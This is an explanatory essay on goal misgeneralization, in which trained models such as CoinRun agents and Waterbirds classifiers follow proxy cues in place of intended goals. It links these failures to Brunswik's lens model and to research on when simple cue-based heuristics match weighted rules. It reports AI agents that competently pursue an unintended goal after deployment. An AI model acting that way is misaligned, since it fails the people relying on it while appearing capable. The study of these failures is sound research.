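# Predicting when a learned proxy will keep tracking the intended goal

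## Learned proxies, cues and intended goals

A learned proxy is a cue or objective that a trained model follows in place of the goal its designers intended. Proxies arise because training data rarely isolate the goal. Other features correlate with it, and a model that follows one of them can score nearly as well in training as a model that follows the goal itself. This does no harm while the correlation holds. After deployment the correlation may fail, and the model then keeps following the proxy, often competently, even though doing so no longer achieves the goal. Psychologists studied a closely related problem decades before machine learning researchers took up this one, when they asked in which environments a person can judge well from a few simple cues.

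Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give a clear example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game, by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The agent starts at the left of a level, receives only the pixels on the screen, and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Software generates varied levels, so memorizing a few routes does not help. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, by the end wall, and the agents became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, consistently across ten training runs with different random seeds.

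The agents had apparently learned to move right. To test whether they had instead learned to go to the wall at the end of the level, the researchers built levels whose end wall an agent could pass through. The agent kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The coin did have a slight effect on the agents' behavior, since they missed it somewhat less often than would a player that could not see it and bumped into it only by chance.

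The agents could still dodge enemies and clear obstacles, whereas agents that had lost their skill would have died or got stuck. Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays capable in the new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. Their formal definition compares two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes. P_agent(τ) is the probability that a goal-directed agent would produce the path, averaged over the goals it might have, and P_device(τ) is the probability that a mechanism without a goal would produce it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new setting is low but, on average, P_agent(τ) > P_device(τ). In a small grid world, where the researchers could calculate both numbers, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while a policy that got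 stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice people judge by watching how the agent behaves.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that can fail in either way. It has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start, and in training it often has a partner that visits them correctly, so it learns to follow the partner. If the experimenters flip its view upside down, it gets stuck, which is a loss of capability. If they replace the partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows it skilfully and is penalised repeatedly, even though its inputs include its own past rewards. A stuck agent usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while the misled one ends far below zero, so the distinction matters when estimating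 how bad a failure would be.

The feedback in these cases was correct, since the game rewarded the coin and the correct spheres. This distinguishes goal misgeneralization from the more familiar problem of a badly written reward. Shah and colleagues also require the model to be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would produce the behaviour. Their definition does not require the network to represent a goal or to want anything.

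### A classifier that reads the background

Proxies are just as common in classifiers. To study them, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest). The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

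The bird is the core cue because it defines the task. The background is a shortcut cue, which goes along with the task in the training data but doesn't define it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) makes the same distinction between core features and attributes that accompany a class without defining it. Many papers call the latter "spurious", which can mislead because the background is informative in the training images, where a rule based only on the background would be right 95% of the time. In CoinRun, the coin is the core cue and the right-hand end of the level is the shortcut cue, which was right every time in training.

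After standard training, the network of Sagawa and colleagues scored 97.3% on average on new images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training data, but 60.0% on the worst of the four groups formed by combining bird and background. A network that used only the background would get every mismatched image wrong, so this one must have used the bird to some extent. When the researchers stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network behaved much more like one that used only the background, scoring 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. The problem persists in *Mind the Tail* (2026), where training on a random subset of Waterbirds gave 52.3% on the worst group, and training on a random subset with a larger share of mismatched images gave 63.7%.

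Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network to minimize its loss on whichever group had the highest loss, while also preventing it from fitting the training images perfectly. Worst-group accuracy rose to about 85%, and average accuracy stayed between 93% and 97%. The training images therefore held enough information for this kind of network to recognize most birds on the wrong backgrounds.

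Still, the evidence is less direct than in CoinRun. It shows that a network of this kind can learn the skill, but not that the standard network had already learned it. Langosco and colleagues say that the two kinds of failure are difficult to disentangle outside reinforcement learning. Heat maps of the image regions that most affect a network's output offer some support. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), the maps for a standard network spread well into the background, while those for a network trained to suppress the shortcut stay on the bird's head, body, wings and tail. But these are a few illustrative pictures, and the accuracy figures are stronger evidence.

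### Brunswik's lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik described a situation of the same shape in his lens model of perception and judgment. On one side is something the judge wants to know but cannot observe directly, which judgment researchers call the criterion and which corresponds to the intended goal of a trained model. On the other side is the judge. Between them lie several cues, each related to the criterion but none of them perfectly, and the judge combines them into a judgment. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give everyday examples: estimating a stranger's intelligence, the chance of rain, or whether a job candidate will succeed. The central idea, as they explain it, is that the judgment and the criterion are two separate functions of the same cues. The judge is accurate to the extent that the two functions match. (In the 1960s Kenneth Hammond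 and others turned this into an equation.)

A cue's validity is how well it predicts the criterion. Brunswik spoke of *ecological* validity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains as the information a cue carries within a particular environment. The same cue may predict the criterion well in one environment and not at all in another. Cues may also correlate with each other, as the bird's shape and the water behind it do.

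A neural network can easily be treated as the judge. Training sets how much the network relies on each cue, and that reliance stays fixed unless someone retrains it, but the cues' validities can change. In the Waterbirds training set, the background indicates the right answer 95% of the time. In the test images, Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird equally between land and water, so the background carries no information about the kind of bird. CoinRun fits a little less neatly because the agent acts instead of giving a verdict, but one can treat the reward's location as the criterion, with the sight of the coin and the direction "right" as two cues to it.

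### Four rules for combining cues

Judges can combine cues in many ways, and researchers on judgment have compared a few simple ones in detail. A favourite test problem, which Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, use throughout their work, is to decide which of two German cities is larger. Suppose that four facts about two towns are available, with the most valid cue at the top:

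| Cue | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Professional football team | yes | yes |
| Exposition site | yes | no |
| University | no | yes |
| Long-distance rail station | no | yes |

The *single best cue* rule looks only at the most valid cue. Both towns have a football team, so the rule has to guess.

*Take-the-best* starts with the same cue but moves down the list until it finds one on which the towns differ, then decides on that cue alone. The exposition site favours Town A, so the rule picks A without checking the university or the station.

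*Equal weighting*, which Todd and Gigerenzer call Dawes's rule, counts the cues in favour of each town. B wins by three to two.

A *weighted linear rule* multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, Town A gets 12 points and Town B gets 11. With flatter weights of 4, 3, 2 and 2, A gets 7 and B gets 8, which reverses the answer.

The rules also differ in what one has to know before using them, as Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, set out. The weighted rule needs every cue value and exact weights. Equal weighting needs every cue value but no weights. For take-the-best it is enough to know the order of the cues by validity, and for the single-cue rule it is enough to know which cue comes first. A network that has learned a shortcut resembles a user of the single-cue rule who has chosen a cue by its record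 in the training data. (The resemblance is loose, since networks can combine cues in ways that none of these four rules describes.)

The table doesn't show which town is larger. Take-the-best is a good choice if an exposition site is a much better sign of size than a university or a station, but if the lower cues are nearly as good, it ignores useful information. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, argued more generally in 1956 that which simplifications suit an organism depends on its environment as much as on its own senses and nervous system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two ways for a bird to feed, neither of which is better in general. Where many insects are on plants and few are in flight, a bird that picks them off the leaves will do better than one that hunts in the air.

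The choice of rule often makes no difference to the answer. Sensible rules disagreed in 8% to 30% of the cases that Hogarth and Karelaia examined, which is less often than one might expect. This makes picking a rule for a stable environment less risky, but it also makes it harder to find out which rule a model has learned, because only the cases where the rules disagree can reveal it.

### The prediction problem

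*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem for agents as predicting how an agent will behave on inputs unlike those it trained on, given its training history and its behaviour on familiar inputs, or that of similar agents. According to the paper, researchers can show what goes wrong but lack a predictive understanding of how it comes about.

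A forecaster typically has the training data and some knowledge of the learner, meaning the network, the training method and the sorts of features that such networks learn easily. The forecaster can usually only guess what deployment will be like. The first step is to use this information to predict which cue the model will use. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills and a proxy that tracks the goal in training but not later. Both conditions are easy to satisfy, but they do not guarantee that the model will adopt the proxy. That depends mostly on the learner's inductive biases, its tendency to reach some solutions sooner than others that fit the data equally well. One such tendency is directly relevant to Waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) argues that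 when a shortcut is frequent and stronger than the core cue, the network fits the shortcut first.

The forecaster must also judge whether the cue will stay linked to the goal. The shortcut causes errors only if the model relies on it and the link breaks. A model that identifies waterbirds by their background would do well on a coast where they never leave the water, and a model that never relied on the background would be unaffected if they did leave.

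How much accuracy the model then loses depends on how heavily it relies on the cue and how often the cue is misleading. In the extreme case, a rule that uses only the background is right exactly as often as bird and background match. Its accuracy is 95% on images like the training images, 50% if each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, and 5% if the original proportions are reversed. A network that also uses the bird will lose less accuracy.

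Testing a model on unseen data cannot show whether it follows the proxy or the goal if those data resemble the training data. Shah and colleagues explain that two settings of the same network's parameters can both do well in training and still behave differently in a new situation. Which of them training produces depends on the inductive biases and partly on chance, such as the random starting values. In CoinRun, running right and fetching the coin earn the same reward in every level whose coin lies at the end, so even a million more such levels would not distinguish the two. The tester needs a separating situation, a case in which following the proxy and following the goal require different behaviour.

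Having a few of these in the data may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that when separating situations are rare in training, a policy with the wrong goal is still approximately optimal by the usual standard of average reward. In Waterbirds they make up 5% of the training images, so no more than five percentage points of average accuracy separate a pure background reader from a flawless classifier. (In CoinRun, a small share of training levels with the coin elsewhere was enough to make the failure much rarer.)

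An average also doesn't show where the errors fall. Bullock and Todd (1999), in *Made to Measure*, imagine students who must choose between two job offers and can ask one of two professors which university to join. One professor is right about 80% of all possible pairs of universities and the other about 70%. The students may still do better asking the second if the first is wrong about the pairs that come up most often or matter most. To choose between the professors, they need each one's record on a representative sample of the decisions students face. A test set drawn from the training data gives the forecaster such a record only if deployment resembles training.

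## Describing the environment: validity, redundancy, dispersion and noise

A judge who relies on one cue and ignores the rest may lose a great deal of accuracy or almost none. Hogarth and Karelaia worked out which to expect from four statistical properties of the environment: how well each cue predicts the goal (validity), how strongly the cues correlate with one another (redundancy), how unequal the validities are (dispersion), and how much of the goal the cues cannot predict even in combination (noise). These properties depend on one another. If the goal is a linear function of the cues, the validities and the correlations among the cues determine how much noise is left.

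In their example, an employer must choose between two job candidates, A and B, using cues such as qualifications and years of experience. The goal is job performance, and the choice is correct if the chosen candidate later performs better than the other would have. These cues vary continuously, unlike the yes/no facts about German cities.

### The lens model equation

The analysis begins with a mathematical version of Brunswik's lens model. One equation describes the environment, in which the goal Y_e is a weighted sum of k cues plus an error:

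Y_e = β_e1·X_1 + … + β_ek·X_k + ε_e

A second equation describes the judge, whose estimate Y_s is a sum of the same cues with the judge's own weights and errors:

Y_s = β_s1·X_1 + … + β_sk·X_k + ε_s

In 1964 Tucker showed how the judge's accuracy follows from these two:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

Every term is a correlation. The averages in the table come from Karelaia and Hogarth, who collected lens model studies covering 259 environments.

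| Term | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement, r_a | how closely the judgments follow the goal | 0.55 |
| Matching, G | how closely the judge's weighted sum follows the environment's | 0.81 |
| Predictability, R_e | how closely the goal follows the best weighted sum of the cues | 0.79 |
| Consistency, R_s | how closely the judgments follow the judge's own weighted sum | 0.80 |
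| Residual correlation, C | how far the two error terms go together | 0.05 |

If the errors are independent, C is zero and the equation reduces to a product:

achievement = matching × environmental predictability × consistency

Predictability therefore limits accuracy, since even a judge with perfect weights and no lapses achieves only R_e. C differs from zero when the judge uses a cue that the researchers left out, or uses the cues in a nonlinear way that happens to suit the environment. Multiplying the three averages gives 0.51, somewhat less than the observed 0.55. Part of the gap comes from C, and part arises because judges who match the environment better also tend to be more consistent (r = 0.42).

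A trained network with fixed weights always weighs the same evidence in the same way, whereas a person may weigh it differently from one day to the next. If the network combined the cues linearly, its consistency would be exactly 1 and its achievement would be G × R_e. Karelaia and Hogarth also calculate this product for people, to estimate what would happen if a linear model of each judge's own policy replaced the judge. The average is 0.64, which is higher than the judges' own average achievement. For a linear network, all the accuracy lost by relying on the wrong cues would appear in the matching term, G.

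### From a correlation to a share of correct choices

Achievement is a correlation, but the employer wants to know how often the choice will be right. Suppose the employer looks only at years of experience, X, and picks the candidate who has more. Experience has a positive correlation, ρ, with performance, Y. Hogarth and Karelaia assume that both variables are normally distributed and rescale them to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Performance is then ρX plus an independent error with a variance of 1 − ρ².

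Subtracting candidate B's values from candidate A's gives a difference in experience, D_X, and a difference in performance, D_Y. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, and their covariance is 2ρ, so their correlation is again ρ. The employer picks A when D_X is positive, and A is the better candidate when D_Y is positive, so the choice is correct whenever the two differences have the same sign.

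Hogarth and Karelaia write the probability that the better-looking of two options, A and B, is actually better as a double integral. They integrate the joint distribution of D_X and D_Y over the region where both are positive, which covers the case in which A is better and looks better. They then double the result because the same case for B is just as likely.

The integral has a simple closed form, which one can find by geometry. Let u be D_X divided by √2. Then D_Y divided by √2 equals ρu + √(1 − ρ²)·w, where w is another standard normal variable, independent of u. On a graph of u against w, the points scatter evenly in all directions from the centre. The condition that D_X is positive selects one half of the graph, and the condition that D_Y is positive selects another half, tilted relative to the first. The two halves overlap in a wedge with an angle of 90° + arcsin(ρ). A wedge of the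 same size on the opposite side holds the points where both differences are negative. Together the wedges take up this share of the full circle:

share of correct choices = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

with the arcsine in radians. With ρ = 0 the wedges are right angles and the employer is right half the time. With ρ = 0.5 the arcsine is 30°, each wedge spans 120°, and the employer is right two times out of three.

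Dunlap proposed the same conversion in 1994 as a way of explaining correlations to people without statistical training. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, gives his formula with a table of values, some of which are:

| Correlation | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 50% | 56% | 63% | 70% | 80% | 86% | 90% |

Dunlap's example is a correlation of 0.40 between the heights of fathers and sons, which Karl Pearson reported in 1896. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's.

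The formula works for any normally distributed score that correlates with the goal, whether the score is a single cue, a sum of cues or a person's overall impression. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) applies the idea to the correlation between an outcome and its prediction from several variables, which is what R_e is. An average predictability of 0.79 therefore corresponds to a ceiling of about 79% correct choices.

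It assumes that the two options are a random pair. Liu and colleagues point out that the same number is also the chance that a case above average on one variable is above average on the other, and that a different cut-off gives a different chance. In their example, a college admission test has a correlation of 0.767 with the US military's aptitude test. Among students who score above 22 on the admission test, slightly more than the national average, 83% should be in the upper half on the military test, but only 43% in the top fifth.

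The word "validity" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Hogarth and Karelaia use it for the correlation ρ, but in the literature on take-the-best it usually means the proportion of correct choices among the pairs on which a cue differs. For normally distributed cues, a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to being right about 70% of the time, and being right 60% of the time corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.31. With yes/no cues, many pairs are tied and the two measures can differ more.

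### What redundancy does to a sum of cues

An employer who adds up several cues with equal weights needs the correlation between the sum and the goal. Suppose that there are k standardized cues with an average validity of v and an average correlation with one another of r. The covariance between their sum and the goal is k·v. The variance of the sum is k + k(k − 1)r, because each cue contributes its own variance of 1 and each pair of cues contributes its covariance twice. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives:

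correlation of the sum with the goal = v·√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

This is the value to put into the arcsine formula. Take three cues, each with a validity of 0.6. Any one of them alone picks the better candidate 70.5% of the time. The accuracy of equal weighting depends on the redundancy:

| Correlation among the cues | Correlation of the sum with the goal | Correct with equal weights | Gain over one cue |
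|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 89.8% | 19.3 points |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 80.7% | 10.2 points |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 74.7% | 4.2 points |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 71.3% | 0.8 points |

Errors tend to cancel out in the sum when the cues are nearly independent, but redundant cues tend to be wrong about the same candidates, so a second or third cue mostly repeats the first. The expression under the square root can be read as the equivalent number of independent cues. Three cues with a mutual correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, while three with a mutual correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to less than 1.4. When r is 0.6, adding more cues of the same kind would never raise accuracy above about 78%.

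The table has no row for uncorrelated cues because three uncorrelated cues cannot each have a validity of 0.6. Their sum would have a correlation of 1.04 with the goal, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. Hogarth and Karelaia faced similar restrictions when they constructed their test environments, so they could not vary validity, redundancy and noise independently.

Because all three cues are equally valid and equally correlated in this example, equal weighting is also the best linear rule, and the correlation in the second column is R_e. The lens model equation then shows where a single-cue judge loses accuracy. At r = 0.1, the one cue correlates 0.63 with the best weighted sum and R_e is 0.95, so achievement is 0.63 × 0.95 = 0.6. At r = 0.6, the cue's correlation with the best weighted sum rises to 0.86 and R_e falls to 0.70, so achievement is again 0.6. Although the judge is equally accurate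 in both environments, most of the errors in the first come from ignoring useful cues, while most of those in the second would remain even with the best weighting of all three cues.

Rieskamp and Dieckmann (2012), in *Redundancy*, treat redundancy as a structure that simple heuristics can exploit. In experiments, people are more likely to rely on a few important cues when the cues are redundant, especially if looking up information is costly. Redundancy is less helpful to someone training a model, because the model loses very little training accuracy by relying on a shortcut that is highly redundant with the core cue.

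### When the cues are unequal

Equal validities are a special case at one extreme. Noncompensatory weights are at the other, with each weight larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, such as 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the cues are yes/no and all point in a known direction, the lower cues combined then can't outweigh a higher one, so take-the-best and the weighted linear rule make the same choices whenever any cue differs. Compensatory weights fall between these extremes. They are unequal, but lower cues can sometimes together outweigh a higher one.

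To see which rules suit which environments, Hogarth and Karelaia calculated the accuracy of several rules in sets of environments with three cues each. Since continuous cues are almost never exactly tied, they adapted take-the-best by letting a cue decide only if the candidates differ on it by more than half a standard deviation. (Thresholds between a quarter and three quarters of a standard deviation gave similar results.) They also included a rule called CONF, which goes through the cues until two of them favour the same candidate. With three cues this amounts to a majority vote. These are some of their results:

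| Validities | Correlation among the cues | Single best cue | Equal weights | Take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% | 76% | 82% |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5 | 80% | 69% | 76% |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1 | 63% | 68% | 66% |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5 | 63% | 63% | 64% |
| 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 | 0.1 | 53% | 53% | 54% |

The best rule depends on dispersion. When one cue is much better than the others, the rules that put it first perform best. When the top two cues are equally good and not very redundant, equal weighting performs best because it uses both. CONF's performance usually follows that of equal weighting closely but is slightly lower.

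The rules perform more alike as noise increases. In both the first and last rows, each cue has half the validity of the cue ranked above it, but in the last row all the cues are eight times weaker. The gap between the best and worst rule shrinks from six points to one. As the cues lose their connection with the goal, every rule's accuracy approaches 50%, so the choice of rule matters less.

Redundancy has a less uniform effect. Hogarth and Karelaia conclude that it generally reduces the differences between rules, as it does with validities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, where the gap falls from five points to one. But with validities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the gap between the single cue and equal weighting grows from four points to eleven. The single-cue rule's accuracy depends only on its own cue, so redundancy doesn't affect it, while equal weighting loses seven points.

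The best weights explain this loss. With a correlation of 0.1 among the cues, the best weights for these validities are about 0.76, 0.31 and 0.09. With a correlation of 0.5, they are 0.9, 0.1 and −0.3. The weakest cue has a positive validity, but its best weight is now negative. It correlates 0.5 with a cue whose validity is 0.8, and that alone would give it a validity of 0.4. Its actual validity is only 0.2, so a high score on it counts slightly against a candidate once the best cue is taken into account. Equal weighting gives it the same positive weight as the best cue, which is a serious mistake here and a much smaller one when the cues are nearly independent.

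Redundancy therefore makes the choice of rule unimportant when the cues are about equally valid. When one cue is much more valid than the rest, redundancy makes the other cues less useful, and a rule that gives them full weight does worse.

The example also shows that a cue's validity and its proper weight are different things. (Hogarth and Karelaia apply the definition of noncompensatory structures to validities, while Karelaia and Hogarth apply it to weights.) In the Waterbirds training images, the background has a high validity, but a judge who recognizes the bird perfectly should give it a weight of zero because it adds nothing. A table of validities would make the background look like an excellent cue, and a reader would also need its correlation with the bird to see that it is dispensable.

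The percentage of correct choices counts all mistakes equally, although hiring someone slightly worse than the other candidate does less harm than hiring someone far worse. Hogarth and Karelaia therefore repeated the calculations with a loss that grows with the square of the difference in performance between the two candidates. The rules kept the same order. Multiplying the loss by a constant, to represent an environment where mistakes do more or less harm, changed the size of the differences between the rules but not their order. Hogarth and Karelaia did not examine cases where a mistake in one direction does more harm than a mistake in the other.

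### How often the rules disagree

Two rules can be equally accurate and still make different choices. Hogarth and Karelaia simulated 5,000 choices in each of 16 environments and found that pairs of rules disagreed 8% to 30% of the time. Noise hardly affected these rates. For instance, the single best cue and equal weighting agreed about as often where the cues predicted the goal almost perfectly as where they barely predicted it.

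The arcsine formula explains why. Two rules agree when both give the same candidate the higher score, so the formula uses the correlation between their scores and does not depend on the goal. For a single cue and the equally weighted sum of k cues, this correlation is √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k). With three cues, the formula predicts 72% agreement at r = 0.1 and 80% at r = 0.5. The simulated averages are 72% and 81%.

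Agreement rises with redundancy. If the three cues correlated at 0.9, the single cue and the sum would agree on about 92% of choices. A tester who drew cases at random from this environment would need many of them to find out which rule a judge is using.

### Fifty-two environments together

Hogarth and Karelaia then fitted one regression for each rule across all 52 of their constructed environments, to estimate how the percentage of correct choices varies with the type of weights, the redundancy and the predictability R_e. The effect of noncompensatory weights is measured relative to equal weights. A dash marks a coefficient that was not statistically significant, and the table omits a small coefficient for compensatory weights.

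| | Single best cue | Equal weights | Take-the-best | CONF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 34.1 | 43.0 | 36.7 | 43.1 |
| Noncompensatory weights | +3.5 | −2.4 | – | −1.7 |
| Redundancy | +6.3 | −6.1 | – | −3.2 |
| Predictability | +45.2 | +40.5 | +48.9 | +36.3 |

The same rule can perform differently in two environments that both have a predictability of 0.7. In one, where the cues have equal weights and correlate at 0.1, the regressions give about 66% for the single cue and 71% for both equal weighting and take-the-best. In the other, where the weights are noncompensatory and the cues correlate at 0.5, the single cue rises to about 72%, equal weighting falls to 66% and take-the-best stays at 71%. Someone who knew only the environment's predictability might reasonably choose take-the-best, which Hogarth and Karelaia suggest is robust to such variations.

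Redundancy helps the single-cue rule in this table because the regression holds predictability constant. The rule's accuracy depends only on the validity of its one cue. If the cues overlap more but together still predict the goal equally well, the best of them must be more valid.

The same qualification applies to take-the-best's apparent insensitivity to redundancy. In the environment with validities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, its accuracy fell from 82% to 76% when the correlation among the cues rose from 0.1 to 0.5. Predictability fell too, but only from 0.88 to 0.85 by Hogarth and Karelaia's figures, for which the regression would predict a loss of about 1.5 points. Redundancy can therefore have a sizeable effect in a particular environment even when its coefficient is not significant across the whole set. The regressions fit the 52 environments closely, explaining at least 95% of the variation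 for each rule, but the researchers chose those environments, and average redundancy took only three values (−0.07, 0.1 and 0.5). The straight lines do not extend to environments outside the range studied, since their intercepts are all below the 50% that guessing would achieve.

### Whether people gain by weighing everything

The best weighted sum is by definition at least as accurate as any other linear rule, but a person has to find the weights and apply them. Hogarth and Karelaia measure how well someone does this by multiplying matching by consistency, G × R_s, and call the product linear cognitive ability. Someone who tries to weigh everything achieves this ability times R_e, while someone who uses the best cue achieves that cue's validity. The two are equally accurate when

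linear ability = validity of the best cue / R_e

With three cues that each have a validity of 0.5 and correlate at 0.1, the break-even point is 0.62. With validities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 0.91, because the best cue already provides most of the predictive information in the cues. Hogarth and Karelaia conclude from these and similar comparisons, some with equal weighting and take-the-best, that a judge generally needs a linear ability above about 0.7 to outperform the simple rules.

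Their figures for very noisy environments need correction. With validities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, they calculate that a judge with an ability of 0.9 would be right 61% of the time, compared with 53% or 54% for the simple rules. This relies on a listed predictability (R_e) of 0.37. But cues with these validities and a mutual correlation of 0.1 can correlate with the goal at only about 0.11, however they are weighted, so the best possible accuracy is about 53.5%. The apparent advantage of weighing everything in noisy environments is therefore not real. If all the validities shrink in proportion, R_e shrinks with them and the break-even point stays the same, at about 0.92 in this case.

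To measure people's linear ability, Hogarth and Karelaia gathered 252 tasks from 77 lens model papers, in which about 5,000 participants made some 320,000 judgments. (The 259 environments of Karelaia and Hogarth are a slightly larger version of the same collection.) The average linear ability was 0.66, and only 11% of the values exceeded 0.9. Experts did no better than novices, although the novices had had a chance to learn before they were assessed. Laboratory and field studies also gave similar results. Average ability was 0.74 in environments with equal weights and 0.60 in those with noncompensatory weights. People also matched the environment less well when they had more than three cues.

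An average of 0.66 against a threshold of 0.7 suggests that people would usually do better with a simple rule, but the margin is narrow. The median in the larger collection is 0.73, and the threshold itself depends on the environment. A comparison within particular tasks is more informative. For 54 tasks with three cues, the published statistics were complete enough to calculate what each rule would have scored:

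| Weights in the environment | Best possible | Average participant | Single best cue | Equal weights | Take-the-best | Take-the-best, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (9 tasks) | 81% | 72% | 65% | 80% | 71% | 70% |
| Compensatory (19 tasks) | 81% | 68% | 69% | 77% | 73% | 68% |
| Noncompensatory (26 tasks) | 82% | 67% | 73% | 74% | 77% | 67% |

In each type of environment, the most suitable rule beat the average participant by eight to ten points. When take-the-best went through the cues in random order, it did only as well as the participants or slightly worse. The single-cue rule also did worse with a randomly chosen cue, and its accuracy in the noncompensatory tasks fell from 73% to 63%. When cues are unequal, the success of either rule depends on knowing which cue to put first.

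In these comparisons, the rules' scores come from formulas that assume perfect execution, and no one in the studies was asked to use the rules. In more than 80% of the three-cue tasks the cues were uncorrelated, so the table is weak evidence about redundant environments. The table also averages over participants who differed widely. Hogarth and Karelaia found data on individuals for only four groups, in tasks with two cues. The best participants were right in 78% to 85% of choices and the worst in 53% to 58%. In one group, 18% of the participants beat take-the-best, and in the other three 7% or fewer did.

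Unlike these participants, a trained network can weigh a hundred cues without effort and applies its weights consistently from one case to the next, so simple rules do not have the advantage over it that they have over inconsistent people. The calculations about the environment still apply to a network because they depend only on the cues, the goal and the weights.

### Where the analysis applies

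Hogarth and Karelaia studied environments with three cues, and expected that adding more could make an important difference, depending on how the cues correlate. For example, with an average validity of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.1 among the cues, the formula for equal weighting gives an accuracy of 60% for one cue, 66% for three and 74% for ten. An image contains far more than ten potential cues, so results for three are a poor guide to how much accuracy a network loses by ignoring most of the available cues.

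The calculations also assume normally distributed variables. Hogarth and Karelaia did not work out results for skewed distributions or for more extreme values than the normal distribution allows. Many cues in machine learning are categories, such as land or water, and the percentages are only rough guides for these. Researchers can still describe such an environment by its validities and correlations, but they have to count the correct choices directly.

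Another assumption is that the goal is a linear function of the cues. Suppose instead that a candidate does well when experience and job difficulty are both high or both low, and badly otherwise. Each cue alone could then have a validity of zero, even though together they predict performance perfectly. A list of validities would make this environment look like pure noise, but a network that can learn combinations of cues might do very well in it.

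Finally, the formulas assume a fixed environment. They use the same validities and correlations for every pair of candidates, and a rule's accuracy is its average over that environment. When three cues with validities of 0.6 correlate at 0.6, using only one of them lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. That figure holds only while the cues keep their measured validities and agree with one another as often as they did when measured. The formulas can't be used to determine how often real data have such a structure.

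## Judging whether a few cues are enough when data are limited

In many real datasets, a rule that stops at the first useful cue makes nearly the same choices as a rule that weighs every cue. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, measured how often this happens. The standard of comparison is a linear rule, which chooses between options A and B by adding up the weighted differences between them:

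choose A if w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + … + w_kΔx_k > 0

Δx₁ is A's value on the first cue minus B's, and w₁ is that cue's weight. The rule chooses B if the sum is negative and guesses if it is zero. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any choices, so only their signs and relative sizes matter. Sometimes even less information is enough to predict the rule's choice.

### When a simple rule must agree with the linear rule

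Option A *dominates* B if at least one cue favours A and none favours B. No term in the linear rule's sum is then negative, so the rule chooses A whatever the sizes of the weights. Equal weighting also chooses A, as does any rule that checks the cues one at a time, in any order, and decides on the first that differs. Rules that check cues this way are called *lexicographic*, because dictionaries order words in the same way. Take-the-best is the lexicographic rule that orders cues by validity.

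*Cumulative dominance* is a weaker condition that also uses the order of the weights. Şimşek illustrates it with two piles of US coins, where the cues are the numbers of each coin and the weights are the coins' values:

| Coin | Pile A | Pile B | Running total, A | Running total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Fifty cents | 4 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Ten cents | 2 | 1 | 12 | 9 |

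Pile A does not dominate B in the simple sense, because B has more fifty-cent coins. But A is ahead in the running total at every step, and that is enough to show that it is worth more, even for someone who knows only which coins are worth more than which. To see why, rearrange the weighted sum:

(w₁ − w₂)Δx₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(Δx₁ + Δx₂) + w₃(Δx₁ + Δx₂ + Δx₃)

If the weights are positive and decreasing, every multiplier here is positive, so the sum is positive whenever A leads in at least one running total and trails in none. For the coins, the sum is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.60, the difference between $8.20 and $5.60.

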